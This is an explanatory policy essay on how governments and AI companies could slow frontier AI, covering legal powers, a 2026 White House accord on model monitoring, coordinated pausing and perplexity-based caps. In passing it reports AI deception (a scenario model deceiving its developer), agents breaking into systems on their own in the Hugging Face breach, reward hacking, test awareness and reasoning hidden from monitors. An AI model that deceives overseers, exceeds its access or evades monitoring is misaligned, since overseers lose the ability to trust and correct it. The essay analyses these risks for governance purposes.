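In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who prove that it has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which protects its lead. The United States eventually makes a deal with China. Humanity survives, but a small committee holds enormous power.

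One vote separates the two endings, but the slowdown succeeds because the researchers also find proof, the safer models are good enough to compete, the government pools the country's computing power and China accepts a deal. The writers could make all of this happen, but a real committee would have to vote without knowing whether any of it would. A slowdown that failed at one of these steps might end much like the race. The comparison is most useful as a list of what a slowdown would need beyond the decision to order it.

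### How developers behaved in 2026

Developers have been more willing to wait than the players of Intelligence Rising. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training and releases during the year, but the delays were short, and neither company said it was about to deploy AGI. Some players also paused at an earlier stage, when they had less to lose. Nobody yet knows whether a company would hold back when it was about to deploy AGI.

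Other events fit the models better. OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of their employees' warnings about monitoring, which is the tradeoff between safety and speed that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The leading companies have also changed their promises to stop so that these depend more on what rivals do.

Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a delay only when the company has a clear lead or its rivals are all being careful, which is when the models predict that restraint is easiest. So it doesn't require a delay in a close race with a careless rival, where the models predict the most corner-cutting.

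It is harder to tell whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Several endorsed pacing in September. Companies in a trust dilemma would do that, but so might companies in a prisoner's dilemma that hoped others would slow down while they continued. Better evidence would be a company passing up a chance to get ahead secretly while its rivals held back.

The models also exaggerate how much time developers lose by being careful. In *Racing to the precipice*, every precaution slows a team down, but in practice carelessness can also waste time. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI had to spend time on an investigation and on rewriting its safety rules. If a company expects an accident to delay it more than prevention would, it has a selfish reason to be careful even in a close race, unless it expects to reach AGI before the accident happens.

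## What a government can do on its own

A government that learns of a candidate model usually doesn't own it, so it has to act on the company that does. Most race models simplify this by treating a government as one player that either races or holds back. A government has seven kinds of power over the company, from asking questions to taking it over. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the American legal basis for each and the soonest that officials could realistically use it.

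| Power | Legal basis in the United States | Soonest use |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | None needed to ask; the Defense Production Act or a congressional subpoena to demand | A day to ask, a month to compel |
| Test the model | Voluntary agreements; no law clearly lets officials insist | A day under an agreement, a year or more without one |
| Discourage release | None needed | A day |
| Require a licence | Export law for access by foreigners; a new law for anything else | A day under export law, a year or more for a new law |
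| Order a halt | No law written for the purpose; emergency powers might serve | A day to issue, weeks to survive in court |
| Compel work for the state | Defense Production Act | A month |
| Take control | A new law and compensation, or wartime powers | A year, or sooner in a war |

### Information, tests and licences

Officials can ask a company about its model at any time. They could demand an answer under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, including by requiring reports and inspecting premises. In October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report any training run above 10^26 computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. A president could issue a similar order within days and get answers within a month, unless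 a company persuaded a judge that the questions had too little to do with defence. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

The US government would find it hard to force a developer to have its model tested, because evaluators need the developer's help to run the model properly. It therefore relies on agreements. Discouraging a release is easier, since an official can do it with a phone call. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them to suppress speech. It is unclear how far that ruling protects the release of a model, and a company that needs the government's goodwill has little reason to go to court over it.

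A general licensing requirement for new models would take much longer to introduce. The accounting firm EY, in its *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), expects that mandatory clearance before release would need an act of Congress, except for companies that sell to the government. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed such a law, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft.

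Export law is the exception, because it already exists and can take effect within hours. The Commerce Department's June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and the company began switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that evening. Export law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. It applies even inside an American laboratory, because giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology counts as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule can apply even when foreign staff use a model indirectly, through company software that sends it requests.

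A similar letter about an unreleased candidate model would deny access to the company's foreign researchers, who may be a large part of its staff. But American researchers could continue working on it, and so could their AI agents, since an agent has no nationality. The government can therefore use this power more effectively to stop deployment than to stop research.

### Emergency powers in court

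No American law lets the president simply order a company to stop training a model. The closest substitute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him block transactions after declaring an emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the property involved must have some foreign connection. Government lawyers could cite foreign spies or investors to meet these conditions. But the act is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training its own model on American soil, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court read it narrowly in ruling that it did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Another law lets the president close communications facilities if war threatens, but no court has decided whether a data centre counts as one.

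The main precedent for taking control dates from 8 April 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to cut supplies during the Korean War. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do it. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized a model's weights without a law authorizing it would face the same objection.

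Even so, Truman held the mills for most of eight weeks. If a halt lasted that long before a court struck it down, it would be longer than Anthropic's six-week training delay. A president who expected to lose in court might still think the extra time worthwhile, though a judge can act much faster.

The US government can lawfully take private property if Congress authorises it and the owners receive fair compensation. Compensation for all of OpenAI could be about $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which the company was seeking money in September. Taking only the model weights and some computing power would cost far less, but the government would then need staff who could run them. Older wartime laws let the president take over plants that refuse military orders. Congress wrote those laws with factories in mind, and an AI company would lose more of its value if its engineers resigned than a factory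 would if its workers did.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. Officials threatened to use it in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought "for any lawful purpose" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

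On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the act to make it remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

The government carried out the first threat but not the second. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon applied the label, which barred defence contractors from using the models in government work. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. In June, Kahn still described the case as open.

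It is unclear whether the Pentagon could have forced Anthropic to comply. The act's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without safeguards was a different product. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model on different terms. An order to retrain a model would have been the most vulnerable in court. An order for priority access to an existing model, or for computing time, looks much more like the orders for steel and medical supplies that the act was written to cover.

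The president might also use the act to stop a model indirectly. It lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, so he might try to direct a company's chips to other work in the middle of a training run. That would be a new use of the power, and the company would certainly challenge it.

### From testing agreements to the June order

For most of 2026 the administration kept to the weaker measures. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it renegotiated those to suit the new administration's priorities. The new agreements cover evaluation before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security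 testing* adds that developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets officials see what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

The White House was meanwhile drafting a broader executive order. According to Hardin, Trump had voiced some support for an AI "kill switch" after Mythos Preview alarmed the banks. But on 21 May he cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes. The signed order allowed the government 30 days with a model, whereas the dropped draft had allowed up to 90 and some in the industry had wanted 14.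 The signed order also gave the commerce secretary a part in the consultations.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
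2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, as might be expected, since they could decline the review.

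The order is poorly suited to a model that might become AGI. Its test measures hacking ability, so a model could automate most AI research and still not be covered. The 30-day period also never starts for a model that the developer keeps internal. Developers may ask for a ruling on a model that is still in development, but officials would get this early warning only if the developer chose to ask.

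Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security (Kahn). By late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation.

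The episode also put pressure on companies to agree to requests that were formally voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. An unnamed source told CNBC that companies would in future need explicit government approval for the partners who get early access to a new model. A White House official replied that the White House gives no such approvals and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate. No law required companies to agree, but they had just seen the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the June order as voluntary in form, while noting the extensive process it set up for review before release.

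The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by 3 August, roughly on the order's schedule. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to or whether it covered anything besides hacking.

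### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump did not take up Amodei's September call for pacing. On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" the technology, backed a rapid expansion of data centres and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them the same day.

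Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. These layers had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

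| Layer | What the company should do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's abilities and alignment in training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or reach systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
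| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Unlike the June order, the accord applies to training as well as deployment, so it covers a candidate model that nobody outside the company has seen. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish. The layers test whether a company's controls work, not whether it should be building the model. An auditor who found a serious fault could report it to the board committee but could not stop the training run.

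A company that publicly promised an audit that never took place might face a claim for deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings such cases, but Duball points out that Trump left it off his list of agencies that would deal with problems caused by AI.

According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

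Five days later he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). He did not say what powers it would have (The News International (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to say how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The December deadlines are its most concrete result so far.

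### Congress, voters and lawsuits

Congress could create any of the missing powers, but it has not passed a law on frontier models. In June two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would require outside audits and incident reports and block state laws on model development for three years. EY thought the bill was unlikely to pass in 2026. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had already made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and described consensus as "elusive" (Duball).

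Senator Bernie Sanders has promised a bill that would force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, going much further than the House draft. It has very little chance in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January, when all unpassed bills expire. The November elections help him somewhat, because Democrats will control both houses. But a ban would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and many Democrats may prefer audits to a ban.

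The elections will probably change the weakest power on the scale first. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and testimony from developers without the administration's cooperation. A committee could call the researchers who work on an unreleased model and ask them under oath what it can do. This would take weeks or months, and companies would resist handing over trade secrets.

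Legislators who want to slow AI development have some public support. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). But the poll came days after a researcher's resignation and Amodei's essay had filled the news, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that a slowdown would be good. The poll doesn't show that 55% would support Sanders's ban, or accept a slowdown if they thought China would pull ahead.

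Lawsuits can proceed without Congress or the president. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. They accuse the company of violating California's computer crime law and argue that it is liable even if its agents acted on their own (Duball). The case was in its early stages at the end of September.

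If that argument succeeds, every developer will have to treat its agents' break-ins as its own. The California law also allows injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something, so a judge could do more than award damages. An order not to run hacking tests without proper isolation would be a natural response to the breach. It would be far harder to get an order to stop building more capable models, because a court normally tailors an injunction to the harm the plaintiffs have proved, and a model that doesn't exist yet hasn't caused any.

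State attorneys general have more leverage than private plaintiffs. They can demand documents early in an investigation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety promises from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. If OpenAI broke those promises, the attorneys general could ask a court to enforce them, which no one outside the company can do under the federal accord.

### Stopping a model made abroad

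European governments face a different problem, because American companies train most frontier models in the United States. The EU's AI Act is stronger than US law, though, and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

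The Commission would probably need months to use these powers, because it has to gather evidence and hear from the company first. The powers also apply only to the European market, so a developer could obey an order to withdraw its model from Europe and keep training it in Texas. Losing European customers would hurt the company, but it might accept the loss if it thought it was months from AGI.

Britain has no comparable law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and has tested several American ones before release, but it can't order a developer to withhold a model. Ministers have more direct power over Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. In a grave emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property. Parliament has to approve them within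 seven days, and they lapse after 30 unless the government makes new ones. Ministers could stop work at the London office within a day or so, but Google could move the project to computers and researchers in other countries.

Neither could therefore stop an American company from training a model at home, but the United States can cut Europe off. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm among foreign politicians in June when Washington used what some had called its "kill switch". A European government that fears a candidate model has to persuade Washington to act, and Washington may be more worried about losing its lead.

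### Protecting the lead or keeping a brake

Supporters of light regulation argue that heavier rules could endanger that lead. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", and warned that other countries would not follow America's rules if it bogged itself down (CNBC). Supporters also argue that officials know too little. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. A slow or ignorant regulator could hold up a harmless model for months while a less careful developer caught up.

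Officials might also abuse the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the NSA director's discretion under the June order a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it dislikes (O'Brien). He gave Anthropic as an example ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who publicly attacked Anthropic during their dispute, is now a vice chair of the task force that supervises the accord.

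Critics argue that voluntary measures fail when they matter most. A company with a candidate model has much to gain by continuing, and nothing in the June order or the accord would stop it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted a review "with real teeth", arguing that industry can't regulate itself (Hardin). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing, while the public suffers the consequences. He wants legal liability and regulation to change that (Duball).

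How much a hold shrinks the lead over China depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI's average estimate of that lead was seven months, so a 30-day halt to all of one company's research would use up about a seventh of it. That loss would be real but not ruinous, and it would occur only if officials used the power. An open-ended ban could use up the whole lead.

Events in June also cast doubt on the idea that light regulation means little interference. The government had no law for dealing with a dangerous model, so it used a law written for exports. Companies faced much of the uncertainty that comes with heavy regulation, and the public still had no reliable way to stop a model that stayed inside a laboratory.

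A narrow power to halt training or internal use would address more of these objections than the present arrangement or a ban. Congress could limit the power to a few named dangers, require written evidence, make each halt expire after 30 days and let a judge lift it sooner. Such a law would not make officials better at recognising a candidate model. It would also bind only American developers, so it would do little to ease the fear that a foreign rival would continue.

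## How companies could slow down together

If Congress doesn't create a power to halt training, the leading companies could still agree to slow down. The Future of Life Institute made the first prominent appeal for this on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

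No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5. In May Google said it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to write shared safety rules. It did not specify what result would end the pause. Developers were under commercial pressure to continue, and nobody could measure whether a half-trained system would turn out more powerful than GPT-4 or check whether a rival had really stopped.

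### Pausing when a model fails a test

Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the research group GovAI published a more precise scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*. It replaces the fixed date with a trigger:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, such as training it further or deploying it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
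4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

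The third step is the hardest to accept, because a company has to stop when another company's model fails. Suppose four companies take part and each has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 34%, so each company would pause more than three times as often as it would for its own failures. Companies would also have a reason to make the tests easy or to search less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. A shared auditor would help with both problems.

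Something like the weakest version happened in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their riskier training, but each decided for itself what to suspend and when to resume.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

By then the pressure was coming from inside the industry. The July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked Washington for help in slowing down, which was a more modest request than the 2023 letter's call for companies to stop at once. But it came from people who could see the unreleased models.

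Amodei took up the staff's phrase in his essay of 12 September, and Musk, Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer lets them in.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
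3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It can't take the second alone, and the third is a matter for states. The other executives could all endorse pacing without agreeing on a speed, so their endorsements left the difficult part undecided.

In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation, which could bind companies that didn't volunteer. He wants a law that includes at least risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is his proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

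Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz agrees with both. These conditions are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a weak federal law to protect it from stronger ones, though they may make a bill harder to pass.

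Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's second. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on successive limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

### How evaluators would check compliance

Embedded evaluators matter most to an agreement because companies that can't check on each other have good reason to cheat. With an employee's access, an evaluator could read the schedule of training runs, see which teams are using the chips, and learn whether researchers are already working with a model that should be in its waiting period. The evaluator could also talk to staff, since an engineer would know whether a supposedly idle project had moved to another team.

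Rivals only need a trustworthy yes or no on whether the company has stayed within the limit. They don't need to see any of this evidence, so a company could prove that it was complying while keeping its training methods secret. Ideally, the same organisation would work inside every company and apply the same standard, like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's version. But that organisation would then know several rivals' secrets, so each company would want strict rules on what information the organisation's staff could take from one company to another.

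Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The White House accord encourages similar arrangements. The companies have not yet agreed on a limit for these evaluators to enforce. OpenAI's leaders also left verification out of their November proposals. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer.

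### Limits based on perplexity

An agreement also needs a measure of how far each company's AI has advanced. Laws in California and New York set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in a training run, but the number of operations is becoming a poor guide. In December the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations than that to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, also reports Anthropic's explanation that better algorithms now contribute more to capability than bigger training runs do.

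OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. For each token, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, finds the natural logarithm and reverses its sign. The average over the whole text is the *log-perplexity*, also called the pretraining loss:

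log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its log-perplexity is 1.04. Its perplexity is *e*^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

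OpenAI measures this on a held-out sample of its own internal code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists most of the figures below and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
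| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.732 | 2.1 | Not public |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects abilities that change the field to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to old mathematical problems turned up one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

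He therefore wants all developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, and would then move on to the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a company reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In December he told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

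A limit might soon start to constrain developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a developer at a log-perplexity of 0.732 would enter the next window in about two and a half months and leave it in about four. At the old rate, it would enter in about 17 months and leave in about 28. The faster rate is estimated from less than a year of models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

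If developers agreed to stop pretraining at 0.70, they would slow only one route to AGI. OpenAI could still pretrain a model up to that limit, then improve it by reinforcement learning, give it better tools, run more copies of it and release it. OpenAI could also look for better pretraining methods, as long as it didn't use them to train a model beyond the limit.

### Objections to a perplexity cap

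Developers' scores are not comparable. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so although its best unreleased model scored 0.225 in November against 0.732 for OpenAI's, the difference doesn't show which company is ahead. Differences in how companies divide text into tokens also affect the scores. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make one dataset for testing every company's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that each company's progress against its own earlier models is informative even without a common scale. Such comparisons would be enough for an agreement in which every company stopped where it was, though companies might object to preserving a rival's lead.

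A more serious worry is that companies would game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also change its training objective or the way it finishes pretraining, perhaps for legitimate reasons. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki. He argues that a company loses almost nothing by making its pretraining loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on tests of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

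Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cheating and expect companies to amend the standard over time. These audits depend on access that only embedded evaluators are likely to have.

The biggest gap in the proposal is that it misses gains made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. A cap at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a cap set in 2023 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

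Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress (the 95% range is about a third to three quarters of the old speed). Progress could be faster than this estimate, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. It could also be slower, because open-weight developers can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and those models would improve more slowly under a cap.

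Kaplan fears that this extra effort would make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek high scores by any means, and a badly designed reward in any of Anthropic's thousands of training environments could have that effect. Anthropic also found that, among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in its alignment tests. Their misalignment scores ranged from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. However, OpenAI has found that models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

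Kaplan's objection also applies to Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, because the company could use those weeks for more intensive reinforcement learning on its existing models. Kaplan would combine pretraining loss with capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. That combination is harder to game, though it gives negotiators more to disagree about. Unlike with the other measures, a company can measure loss before the riskier stage of training begins.

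Even if nobody gamed the cap, companies would still end up with better methods they weren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*. If the agreement collapsed, a company could apply a year's worth of discoveries at once, and anyone who stole the methods might apply them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods, but they still think a simple cap is better than none, since the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress.

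### How much time a lead can buy

If every leading American company slowed down together, Chinese developers might not. Suppose the Americans lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed, while the Chinese developers keep their own speed. The gap closes by 1 − *r* months every month, so the lead is gone after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. In that time the Americans make *rL*/(1 − *r*) months' worth of normal progress. The delay is the difference between these two amounts, which is *L* months regardless of *r*.

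Amodei's waiting periods provide an example. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 120 days and research stands still during the wait. A 14-day wait then cuts the speed to 120/134, or 90%. With Epoch AI's average estimate of a seven-month lead over China, the figures are:

| Slowdown | Speed | Lead lasts | Progress meanwhile | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 0% | 7 months | None | 7 months |
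| 90-day wait | 57% | 16 months | 9 months' worth | 7 months |
| 60-day wait | 67% | 21 months | 14 months' worth | 7 months |
| 14-day wait | 90% | 67 months | 60 months' worth | 7 months |

Researchers would keep working with older models during a wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller and the lead would last longer.

The speed companies choose determines when researchers get the extra time and which models they can study. A complete stop today gives them seven months with today's models. A gentle slowdown spreads the time over stronger models, but AGI may arrive before researchers have used all of it. If AGI were only ten months' normal progress away, a 14-day wait would delay it by little more than a month. Amodei thinks researchers learn more from stronger models, which is a reason to save most of the delay for later, but a company that saves it for too long may not recognise when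 to stop.

American companies can gain more time by agreeing to slow down together. A company two months ahead of its nearest American rival can gain only two months by slowing alone before it loses its lead. If all the American companies slow together, the limit is their lead over China. Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two" without America losing that lead. If the lead is seven months, that's possible only if China slows too, which is one reason he supports tighter controls on chip exports.

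The follower's speed probably depends on the leaders'. If a share *c* of the follower's progress comes from copying them, its speed falls to 1 − *c*(1 − *r*) when they slow. The lead then shrinks more slowly, and the total delay rises to *L*/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 40%, a seven-month lead allows a total delay of almost 12 months. The actual delay would be somewhat shorter, because at first the follower could still copy models and methods that the leaders had already released.

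A follower might instead speed up because it saw a chance to win. If it found the money to go 25% faster while the Americans ran at 67%, the lead would be gone after 12 months, and the Americans would have delayed AGI by only four months. If the follower kept up its pace, the delay would keep shrinking after that. An announcement that the leaders are slowing could have either effect, so they would need to watch the follower's progress as well as their own.

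### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it hard for companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts treat most deals between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever their purpose. Companies that lose a private lawsuit pay three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

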